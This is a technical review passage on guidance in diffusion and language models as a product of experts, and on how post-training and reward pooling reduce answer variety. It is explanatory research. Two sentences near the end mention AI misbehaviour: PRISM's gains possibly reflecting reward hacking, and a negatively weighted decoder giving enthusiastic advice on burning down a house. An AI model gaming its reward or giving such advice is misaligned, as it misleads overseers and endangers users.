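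If p(x) is the reference policy and p(x|c) is the principle policy, the target is π_ref^(1−γ) · π_i^γ, the formula for a single reward with weight γ. Raising the weight to γ has the same effect as dividing β by γ. By Bayes' rule, the target also equals p(x) · p(c|x)^γ after rescaling, so the implied reward is log p(c|x), the log-probability an ideal classifier assigns to the condition. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) describes guidance as a product of two experts, one for how plausible an image is and one for how well it fits the condition.

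Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, reach the same formula from language model training. To teach a model a rule, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss, they have it revise its own answers and treat every revision as better than the original. If π− is the distribution of original answers and π+ that of revisions, the reward that fits these comparisons is log(π+/π−). Training from π− with KL coefficient β then has the optimum

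π(y) ∝ π+(y)^(1/β) · π−(y)^(1−1/β),

which is guidance with γ = 1/β. A β of 1 reproduces the revisions, and a β of 2 gives the geometric mean of the two distributions. A β of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 10, somewhat stronger than the range of 3.5 to 7.5 that *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Narrower and past the mean

Suppose all images lie on a line and follow N(0, 2), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, while those that fit the condition follow N(1, 1). At γ = 3, the exponent is 3 on the conditional distribution and −2 on the unconditional one. The precision is 3 · 1 − 2 · ½ = 2, so the variance is 0.5. The mean is the precision-weighted average, (3 · 1 · 1 − 2 · ½ · 0)/2 = 1.5. The target is N(1.5, 0.5), which is narrower than the conditional distribution and centred past its mean.

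For any γ, the target's variance is 2/(γ + 1) and its mean is 2γ/(γ + 1). As γ grows, the variance shrinks towards zero and the mean approaches 2, the point where p(x|c)/p(x) is highest and the condition is easiest to recognise. Cubing the conditional distribution would also narrow it, to N(1, 1/3), but would leave its mean at 1. The mean shifts because guidance also divides by the unconditional distribution, which lowers the probability of images that are common whatever the condition.

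A larger reward weight would have a similar effect on answers. A policy trained with an honesty reward and a very small β would favour answers that score higher for honesty than the typical honest answer, and some of these might be needlessly blunt.

### Inception Score and FID

Ho and Salimans tested guidance on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and reported two measures. One is the Inception Score, which uses a standard image classifier to label the generated images. The score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between the label probabilities for each image and those for the whole set. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes. Losing variety within a class barely affects the score, since a generator could produce the same clear image for every malamute without lowering it.

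The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the classifier's internal features for generated images and the other to its features for real images. A lower FID is better, and both bad images and missing variety can raise it.

These are Ho and Salimans' results for images of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps:

| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
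|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3.0 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The Inception Score keeps rising as γ increases, while FID is best at γ = 1.3 and is worse at γ = 2 than without guidance. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, FID is best at γ = 1.1, where it is 1.55, and rises to 26.22 at γ = 5. In Ho and Salimans' figures, FID rises beyond the optimum, although they write that it decreases with guidance. FID can't separate lost variety from other distortions, such as the saturated colours they noticed in strongly guided images. But their sample grids do show less variety as guidance increases.

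They end by asking whether the loss of variety is acceptable, and warn that it may do harm in deployed systems where the data already underrepresent something. This resembles the problem of minority views among raters. *Initialization is Half the Battle* measured variety more directly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. As γ rose from 3.5 to 7.5, recall fell, meaning that the generated images resembled a smaller share of the real ones. The Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct images in a set, also fell.

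Bradley and Nakkiran offer an explanation for the early improvement in FID, even though a perfect model would match the real images best at γ = 1. In their simulation, most of the conditional data lie in one large cluster, and the network learns the scores accurately only near it. Without guidance, the network's samples are inaccurate away from that cluster. At γ = 3, almost all samples fall in the large cluster, so the errors shrink but the smaller clusters disappear. Guidance removes noise here as sharpening does, and like sharpening it can also remove legitimate minority data.

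Better adherence to a condition doesn't always reduce variety. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares three ways of guiding a generator towards a class on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The most accurate method also had the highest recall, a measure of variety. Its recall was 22% higher than that of one of the other methods and slightly higher than the 0.430 of ordinary classifier guidance. How much variety guidance removes may therefore depend partly on how the sampler applies it.

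### Guided sampling misses its own target

The samplers generally don't produce p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ). At each noise level, the guided score is the score of a product of two noisy distributions. Sampling from the target would require the score of the target after noise is added to it, and adding noise to a product gives a different distribution from multiplying the noisy distributions. Similarly, pooling token by token gives a different distribution from pooling over whole answers.

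Bradley and Nakkiran prove this with Gaussians that allow an exact solution. In their first counterexample the unconditional distribution is N(0, 2) and the conditional is N(0, 1). The target's variance is 2/(γ + 1), but the samplers produce

DDPM: (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1)

DDIM: 2^(1−γ).

For large γ, DDPM's variance is about half the target's (the paper says twice, but its formulas give half), and DDIM's shrinks exponentially. The example above, with the conditional N(1, 1), has the same variances. Solving the paper's equations for that case gives the means as well:

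| γ | Intended target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(1, 1) | N(1, 1) | N(1, 1) |
| 3 | N(1.5, 0.5) | N(1.75, 0.39) | N(2, 0.25) |
| 7.5 | N(1.76, 0.24) | N(1.99, 0.14) | N(2.40, 0.011) |

Both samplers overshoot further than the formula does and produce less varied samples. Changing γ in the formula can't account for this, since no finite γ gives a target with a mean of 2 or more.

Their second counterexample has two equally common clusters, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the condition selects the left one. The clusters hardly overlap, so p(x|c)/p(x) is close to 2 almost everywhere in the left cluster and close to zero in the right one. Raising a nearly constant ratio to a power changes almost nothing, so the target stays close to N(−3, 1) for any moderate γ above 1. Both samplers still shift the mean, and DDIM also makes the distribution lopsided. The clusters merge at high noise levels,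 so guidance pushes samples away from the right cluster early on, and the later steps don't undo it.

Bradley and Nakkiran show that a product is still involved. In the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between an ordinary DDIM denoising step for the conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics, a method that moves samples uphill in log-density while adding noise. The Langevin step moves samples towards the noisy product with exponent 2γ − 1, which is 5 at γ = 3. A single Langevin step per noise level is too short to reach the product, but more steps bring the samples closer to it.

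Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, also call the sharpened-distribution account a misconception. In their experiments with points on a line, guidance worked by pushing samples away from the boundary between classes. The classifier's mistakes dominated the result when a separate classifier provided the guidance. With a poor linear classifier at strength 1, a noticeable share of the samples for one class landed in the other, even though the diffusion model was unchanged.

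Reward training has no noise levels, and its exact optimum is the product. The image results therefore support the claim that a larger exponent reduces variety, but they are a poor guide to how much variety a given β would remove from a language model. In the Gaussian example, an estimate of that loss from guided samples would be too high. Real image models are harder to judge. Bradley and Nakkiran note that DDPM and DDIM with guidance can differ greatly in theory but appear to behave similarly in practice, and they leave the reason as an open question.

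### Getting variety back

Recent methods try to recover variety while keeping guidance strong, often by choosing the starting noise. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha et al., 2026) optimises the starting noise of a whole batch together. Before any denoising, its method, DetNO, has the network predict roughly what each image will look like and builds a matrix of the similarities between these predictions. It then adjusts the noise to increase the matrix's determinant, which is near zero when any image is almost redundant given the others. A second term keeps each prediction near its original, because without it some images came out cartoonish or with corrupted colours.

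The experiment used 2,000 captions, with five images per caption from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, and three per caption from SDXL. The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of images in the set.

| Model | Vendi Score before | Vendi Score after | Highest possible | ImageReward before | ImageReward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 5 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
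| SDXL | 2.86 | 2.89 | 3 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.25 | 4.40 | 5 | 1.050 | 1.011 |

DetNO closed between a fifth and a quarter of the gap to the maximum on each model. ImageReward, a learned measure of how much people would like an image, stayed level on the oldest model and fell slightly on the other two.

The extra variety also helped in training classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained them on one real photograph per class plus 16 generated ones. Replacing standard samples with DetNO's raised accuracy from 52.2% to 54.2% on 37 pet breeds, and from 24.6% to 26.3% on 200 bird species. With eight real photographs per class, the gain on pets disappeared.

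Other attempts have had mixed results. The method in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, which also selects better starting noise, raised the diversity measures at every guidance strength tested. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports that two earlier methods failed to beat plain independent sampling on FLUX.1-dev, a recent image model. They were particle guidance, which pushes the images in a batch apart during denoising, and interval guidance, which applies guidance at only some noise levels. Lee and colleagues likewise found no benefit from particle guidance on Stable Diffusion 3, where the Vendi Score was 4.249 with it and 4.252 without.

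DetNO optimises the batch as a whole, which helps people who see every image in it. A chatbot user usually sees only one answer, so a more varied batch would help them less than a flatter distribution would.

### Composing conditions with "and", "or" and "not"

A developer who sums several reward models is closer to someone who combines several conditions in one image. For "and", *CoInD* (2025) starts from the unconditional score and adds, for each condition, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. In terms of densities this is

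p(x) · Π (p(x|c_i)/p(x)),

which is the summed-reward policy with each condition in place of a principle. The formula is exact if, for any given image, the conditions are independent of one another. The tests in *CoInD* combine a digit with a colour, or specify all six attributes of a simple 3D scene. Only one image meets all six, so the loss of variety is exactly what the user wants.

*Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (2025) includes test cases with much less agreement. In one, each expert covers a circle, and the correct "and" contains only the two points where the circles cross, out of the infinitely many each expert allows. In another, each expert is uniform over its own rectangle. The rectangles don't overlap, so each expert vetoes everything the other allows, and the correct "and" is empty.

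A sampler that adds scores would still return a sample for the two rectangles. Adding noise spreads both distributions over the whole plane, and at any noise level their product is highest midway between the rectangles. Samples following the summed scores would tend to end up there, where neither expert assigns any probability. As with a geometric pool at very low overlap, the output alone would not show that the experts conflict.

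Adding scores also fails to give the exact product in milder cases, for the same reason that guidance does. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) corrects this by using models that provide a density as well as a score. The method runs many samples in parallel and repeatedly resamples them so that they follow the product of the two noisy densities.

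*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* points out that an ordinary diffusion model provides only the gradient of the log-density, which is enough to combine models into a product ("and"). Combining their scores into the score of a mixture ("or") also requires knowing how the models' densities compare at the same point, though one can sample from a mixture without this information by picking a model at random and using it alone. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) proves that a mixture of diffusion models is itself a diffusion model. Its score is a weighted average of the separate scores, with each weight equal to the probability that the current noisy image came from that model. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same kind of average for models that work on discrete data. As an image takes shape, one weight usually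 approaches 1, so the sampler ends up following one expert rather than a compromise between them.

The usual way to express "not" is to divide by the unwanted distribution. Unlike a veto, division keeps favouring images further from the unwanted region, even when they are already well outside it. For example, dividing N(0, 2) by N(1, 1) raised to the power ¼ gives N(−1, 4), which is wider than the original and has moved away from the unwanted region. At a power of ½ or more, the result can't be rescaled into a distribution because its density no longer falls off far from the centre.

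*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces fixed weights with weights that depend on how probable each condition currently is. One can see the advantage by multiplying p(x) by 1 − p(c|x), the probability that the unwanted property is absent. The gradient of its logarithm is

−[p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x))] · ∇ log p(c|x).

The weight in square brackets is 9 when the property has a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%. The push is therefore strong when the property is likely and fades once the property is gone. A reward model for a prohibition could work the same way, giving all clearly harmless answers the same score.

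### Guidance in language models

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to text. A language model needs no special training for this, because deleting the prompt gives the unconditional prediction. At each step, the method multiplies each possible next token's log-probability given the prompt by γ, subtracts γ − 1 times its log-probability without the prompt, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a token-level product, so it only approximates the formula for whole texts.

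At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage on the LAMBADA benchmark rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of the far larger PaLM-540B. But all four LLaMA models did worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with the smallest falling from 56.0% to 52.7%. When models reasoned step by step about arithmetic, weak guidance raised accuracy. Strong guidance lowered it, although more answers ended in a valid format than with no guidance.

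Guidance also lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures are in nats, the effective number of next tokens halved, from about 220 to 110. Sanchez and colleagues did not measure the variety among whole answers, and it could have changed by much more or much less.

Guidance can overshoot in text too. In one example, a model was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It ignored the instruction without guidance, but at γ = 5 its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

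Dividing by the unconditional probability can also promote tokens that make little sense. Suppose a sensible next token has probability 0.5 with the prompt and 0.25 without it, while an odd one has probability 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. The prompt doubles the sensible token's probability and multiplies the odd one's by a hundred. At γ = 3, their weights before rescaling are 0.5 · 2² = 2 and 0.001 · 100² = 10, so the odd token becomes five times as likely as the sensible one.

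*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) blocks such tokens by setting the guided probability to zero for any token whose ordinary probability given the prompt is below a fraction α of the most likely token's. With α = 0.1, the cutoff in this example would be at least 0.05, which removes the odd token. This gives the ordinary prompted model an absolute veto over the guided product. The paper acknowledges that the rule departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance but reports that it works well in practice.

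### One condition or several rivals

Guidance usually amplifies a single condition, so it provides evidence about sharpening and much less about vetoes between rival principles. The unconditional distribution contains the conditional one, since p(x) is the sum of p(c) · p(x|c) over all conditions. Any image that is likely given the prompt therefore has at least some probability without it. The two distributions in the formula can't rule out each other's most likely images, whereas a welfare policy and an honesty policy can rule out each other's most likely responses. Guidance mostly suppresses images that fit labels the user didn't ask for.

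The implied reward, log p(c|x), also can't exceed zero, like the log-sigmoid rewards of Wang and colleagues and unlike a raw reward. Once an image fits its label perfectly, its reward can't increase further.

The work on combining conditions with "and" involves several experts, but most of the conditions are compatible, such as a digit and a colour. The disjoint rectangles conflict completely, but they are only two simple shapes. A closer test would combine two prompts whose typical images exclude each other and count how often the generator returns an image that fits neither prompt. It would also need to vary the guidance strength γ to find out whether stronger guidance makes those images more common.

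## Diversity and balance measured in language models

Language models' answers become less varied during training even with a single reward model, and some of this loss occurs before any reward model is used. So if a model trained on several principles gives less varied answers, multiplying experts is only one possible cause.

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), compared models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, with models that also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. This result pointed to the reward stage as the cause of the lost diversity, but later work suggests that which stage is responsible depends on what the earlier stages did.

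### Where the variety goes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. Three training paths start from the same base model. The Think path fine-tunes it on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then applies DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The Instruct path starts from the fine-tuned Think model, fine-tunes it further on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then applies the same DPO and reinforcement learning stages. The RL-Zero path applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

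The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between pairs of vectors. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Path | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
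| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the Think path, the effects of the two stages that use preferences or rewards cancel out, so imitation accounts for the entire loss of variety. On the Instruct path, those two stages account for 28 of the 66 points lost. DPO seems to remove more variety when the earlier stage has left more to remove. The Instruct path's fine-tuning figure is a net result, because that model inherited the Think model's narrowness and then regained about 40% of the lost variety in the median task. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when variety disappears. The two paths differ in several ways, so comparing them can't completely isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a reward stage's apparent effect depends on what came before it.

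RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, and in the closed-form solution the optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Yet the models kept 93% of their variety, so training must have stopped far from that optimum or left many answers tied for the highest score. The models also learned less, getting 50% to 61% right on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

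Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. This filter can't be applied to questions without an agreed answer. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested topics, where the lost answers may have been legitimate views.

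Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. In creative writing, the Think model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The model told much the same story in different words, and a judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The experiments with MARA found a similar difference between diversity of phrases and diversity of meaning.

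### Views a model can no longer take up

A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for another view and get it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of each of six scales, using SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

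After a small fraction of the first pass through the SFT data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words. The models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. When they failed on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt asked for. In both DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the problem worse.

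In most of these failures, the model also could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. It recognised the right answer but refused to give it in only a small share of cases. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so the model had not permanently lost the other view.

This matters for systems that multiply separately trained policies, because finding a compromise requires the honesty policy to rank answers it would never give, including the ones the welfare policy prefers. If training on honesty has damaged its ability to tell those answers apart, its probabilities for them may be little better than noise, but they will still affect the product. Summing the scores of separate reward models avoids this problem, since reward models don't have to produce answers.

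Dierking and colleagues deliberately made training one-sided. In the standard setting, every label favoured the same end of the scale. Deployed models learn from many objectives at once, so they would probably lose less. The experiments also measure which side an answer takes, which doesn't capture any variety among answers on the same side.

One proposed remedy is for developers to specify how often each perspective should appear and then maximise reward while staying close to those proportions. In theory, the resulting policy changes the share of each perspective but keeps the ordinary RLHF distribution of answers within each perspective.

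### Three rival explanations

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising average reward. Let a be an answer's reward minus the current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient, the logarithm of the odds of answer i against answer j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where p is each answer's current probability. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both good answers. The more common one gets a push of 0.10 and the other a push of 0.06, which widens the gap between two equally good answers. The gap grows more slowly as the bad answer disappears, because a then shrinks towards zero.

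With a KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum, at which equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. A policy that reaches this optimum has therefore not collapsed onto one of them, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that the penalty only opposes it. Experiments with a penalty have given different results. GX-Chen and colleagues saw runs collapse onto one of two equally rewarded numbers, while in a toy experiment described below, the policy kept both rewarded regions whenever the penalty was above zero.

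Answers that a model can reach in many ways have an extra advantage. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. After training with ordinary GRPO, the model reached the first outcome nearly every time. A moral position with many natural phrasings might benefit in the same way.

One proposed remedy for diversity loss divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current group of samples. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, it raised the share of solutions the model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. Without a KL penalty, the target distribution under this rule gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is the sum of two non-negative rewards, the target is a weighted mixture of the targets for each reward alone, so adding rewards would average policies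 instead of multiplying them.

Self-distillation is another way to lose variety. The model acts as its own teacher by reading a correct solution to a problem and then scoring its own fresh attempts at the same problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum, which can be rearranged as

π(y) ∝ π_0(y)^(β/(1+β)) · Π π_0(y|d)^(p(d)/(1+β)).

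Here π_0 is the original model, d is a demonstration, p(d) is the probability of drawing it, and β sets the balance between closeness to the original model and agreement with the teachers. The exponents sum to one, so the distribution in this supposed rival explanation is also a geometric pool. Each teacher assigns higher probability to attempts that resemble its own demonstration, so most teachers assign low probability to an unusual but correct approach.

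The table averages results over four science subjects. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Model | Training | Single attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

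Self-distilled models did better on a single attempt, but extra attempts helped them much less. In a separate task about finding paths through a graph, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used sets of outside demonstrations with increasing variety, but the trained models' outputs stayed low in variety with every set. A geometric pool would behave this way, since it favors outputs that all the teachers give reasonable probability and doesn't reproduce the full range of the teachers' outputs. In a toy experiment by the same group with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation kept only one region at every strength of the KL penalty.

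The third explanation is bias in the preference data. Dierking and colleagues note that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the trained model. As in the earlier 80/20 example, this can happen with only one reward model.

### What a fair test of pooling would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of combining reward models, an experiment would need to keep the reference policy, prompts, training method, number of steps and sampling settings fixed. It would also need to vary the number of reward models separately from their total strength, because adding a second reward model usually makes the total reward vary more.

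The four-answer example from the first section shows what can go wrong. The table adds a case where the developer counts the welfare reward twice.

| Training reward, with β = 1 | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Welfare counted twice | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Welfare plus honesty | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Average of welfare and honesty | 1.05 | 2.9 |

The drop in variety from 2.1 effective answers in the first row to 1.6 in the third comes from the larger total reward, not from pooling. Doubling the welfare reward alone reduces variety to 1.5, so at equal strength, adding the opposing principle slightly increases variety. Adding it can instead reduce variety when the two experts share only one acceptable answer.

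The experiment therefore needs at least four kinds of model: models trained on each reward alone, on each reward at the strength of the sum, on the summed reward, and on the average. It also needs a mixture, which requires no further training because a program can pick one of the single-reward models at random for each answer.

Matching the models by their KL divergence from the reference policy would be a poor substitute. With a uniform reference, the divergence determines the entropy, so matched models would have equal variety by construction. The test would also need a training algorithm that keeps the scale of the rewards, because GRPO treats their sum and their average alike.

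Finally, the researchers would have to measure variety in meaning among good answers. They could compare whole answers, including only those that reach a minimum score on every principle, as judged by a model not used in training. Entropy per token can be misleading. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' science tests, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but solved fewer questions with 16 attempts.

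### Multi-objective decoding

Several systems already multiply models trained for different objectives. At each step, Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding chooses the token that gives the partial answer the highest weighted product of the models' probabilities. Because it always takes the top token, it gives the same answer every time. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't define a policy to sample from, so they can't measure its KL divergence from the reference policy.

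They mostly compared the decoding method with "rewarded soups", which averages the models' parameters, and with training on the weighted sum of rewards. For summaries, using LLaMA2-7B models trained separately for quality and faithfulness, decoding generally gave better trade-offs than either. For an assistant with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, decoding achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging. But training on the weighted sum balanced harmlessness and humour better.

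The largest test combined three separately trained TÜLU models, one each for coding, safety and general quality. The table lists their weights in that order.

| Model or weights | General reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic answers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Product, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
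| Product, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With equal weights, the product is better at reasoning than any of the three models and is almost never toxic, but it is worse at coding than all of them. One possible reason is that a token-by-token compromise between two working programs may not run. Putting three quarters of the weight on the coding model raises the product's coding score above that model's own.

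Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights, which divide by a model's probabilities. With a weight of 5 on a helpfulness model and −4 on a safety model, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9 and the system gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. A developer who lets users set the weights would need to rule out negative values.

The guarantee for imperfect models is loose. If each model's log-probabilities are within L of their ideal values and its divergence from the reference policy is at most C, the product falls short of the best possible objective value by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. At C = 5, this bound is already about 300L.

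### Choosing weights for the worst-off objective

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mixing Preference Optimization, which chooses the weights automatically. Despite its name, the method returns a geometric pool rather than a mixture. It first rescales each reward to β · log(π_i/π_ref), which puts all the objectives on one scale, and then looks for the policy that does best on its worst objective.

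After this rescaling, the reward minus the penalty for principle i equals −β · KL(π‖π_i). MPO therefore finds the policy that minimizes the largest divergence, averaged over prompts, from any principle policy. This policy is the geometric pool whose weights minimize the average of log Z, where Z is the overlap. These weights put the most emphasis on principles that are hard to reconcile.

This makes MPO insensitive to duplicates. If a developer includes the honesty policy twice, the two copies share a single weight. In one experiment the humour model received a weight close to zero, which Wang and colleagues explain by the harmlessness model's already high humour scores. MPO also ignores how plausible each principle is, which is a drawback under moral uncertainty. A principle policy that is far from all the others pulls the result towards itself even if the developer thinks its principle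 is almost certainly wrong.

They trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5-7B with DPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They then compared MPO with rewarded soups and with MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one model to maximise the lowest of several rewards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each system against the reference model. The table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
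|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO has the best minimum in both settings, but at β = 0.1 that minimum is below 50%, so the judges found it less helpful than the reference model. At β = 0.5 it beats the reference on every measure. A larger β keeps the three policies closer together, so they overlap more, which may be why the compromise lowers the scores less. Two values of β are too few to establish this.

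### PRISM multiplies what it says it mixes

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding rewards forces conflicting goals to compete in every training update. Their method, PRISM, learns a "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy for failures. The combined policy is

π(y) ∝ Π π_k(y)^(α_k) / π_neg(y)^γ, where Σα_k − γ = 1.

PRISM is a product of experts because, at every token, it adds the weighted logits (unscaled log-probabilities) of the positive policies and subtracts those of the negative policy.

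The negative policy learns to produce answers that do badly on at least one objective, even if they do well on the others. Dividing by it makes those answers less likely and so strengthens the veto. In the experiments on steering the model, γ was only 0.05, so this extra veto was fairly weak. All the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, so using three rewards increased the time per answer by only about 5%. During training, the combined policy generates the sample answers and becomes the reference policy for the next round, so its preferences can build up over time.

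The main results come from science questions, with one reward for the correct answer and another for the required format. "Summed" means GRPO on the sum of the two rewards.

| Model | Training | ScienceQA format | ScienceQA accuracy | GPQA format | GPQA accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Summed | 74.1 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | PRISM | 95.3 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 33.0 | 62.7 |
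| Qwen2.5-3B | Summed | 99.8 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 29.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PRISM | 99.0 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 31.9 | 69.3 |

The overall score averages format, accuracy, and the share of answers that get both right. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM leads the summed reward by 21.3 points, but accuracy contributes less than one point of that lead. Most of the gap arises because the model trained on the summed reward rarely learned to put its GPQA answers in the required format. On Qwen2.5-3B, where both models learned the format, the lead is only 0.6 points. For a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report 71.3 for PRISM, but the component scores in their table average 65.9, compared with 63.2 for the summed reward.

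Tests on tool calling help explain PRISM's advantage over plain summing. Plain summing got the format right 64% of the time and PRISM 95%. But GDPO, which standardises each reward before summing, reached 94%, and so did a version of PRISM with one shared positive policy instead of one for each reward. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so their unequal spread probably explains much of plain summing's poor result. Separate policies still seem to help a little. Accuracy on the standard tool-calling check was 53.5% for full PRISM, 52.6% with the shared policy, 52.1% for GDPO and 51.3% for plain summing.

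The helpfulness and safety tests more closely resemble a conflict between principles. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with one reward model for each goal and scored the results on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Summed, useful | PRISM, useful | Summed, harmless | PRISM, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

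PRISM scores higher on both goals in every comparison, but only by 0.02 to 0.16 points, and the paper reports no margin of error. The scores also appear to come from the same reward models that guided training. If so, the gains could reflect reward hacking.

Users can change PRISM's weights without retraining. In one example, a user asks for two cinema tickets. The model calls the tool that buys them when most of the weight is on correctness, but writes a well-formed request for show times instead when most of the weight is on format.

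### No measure of variety and no true mixture

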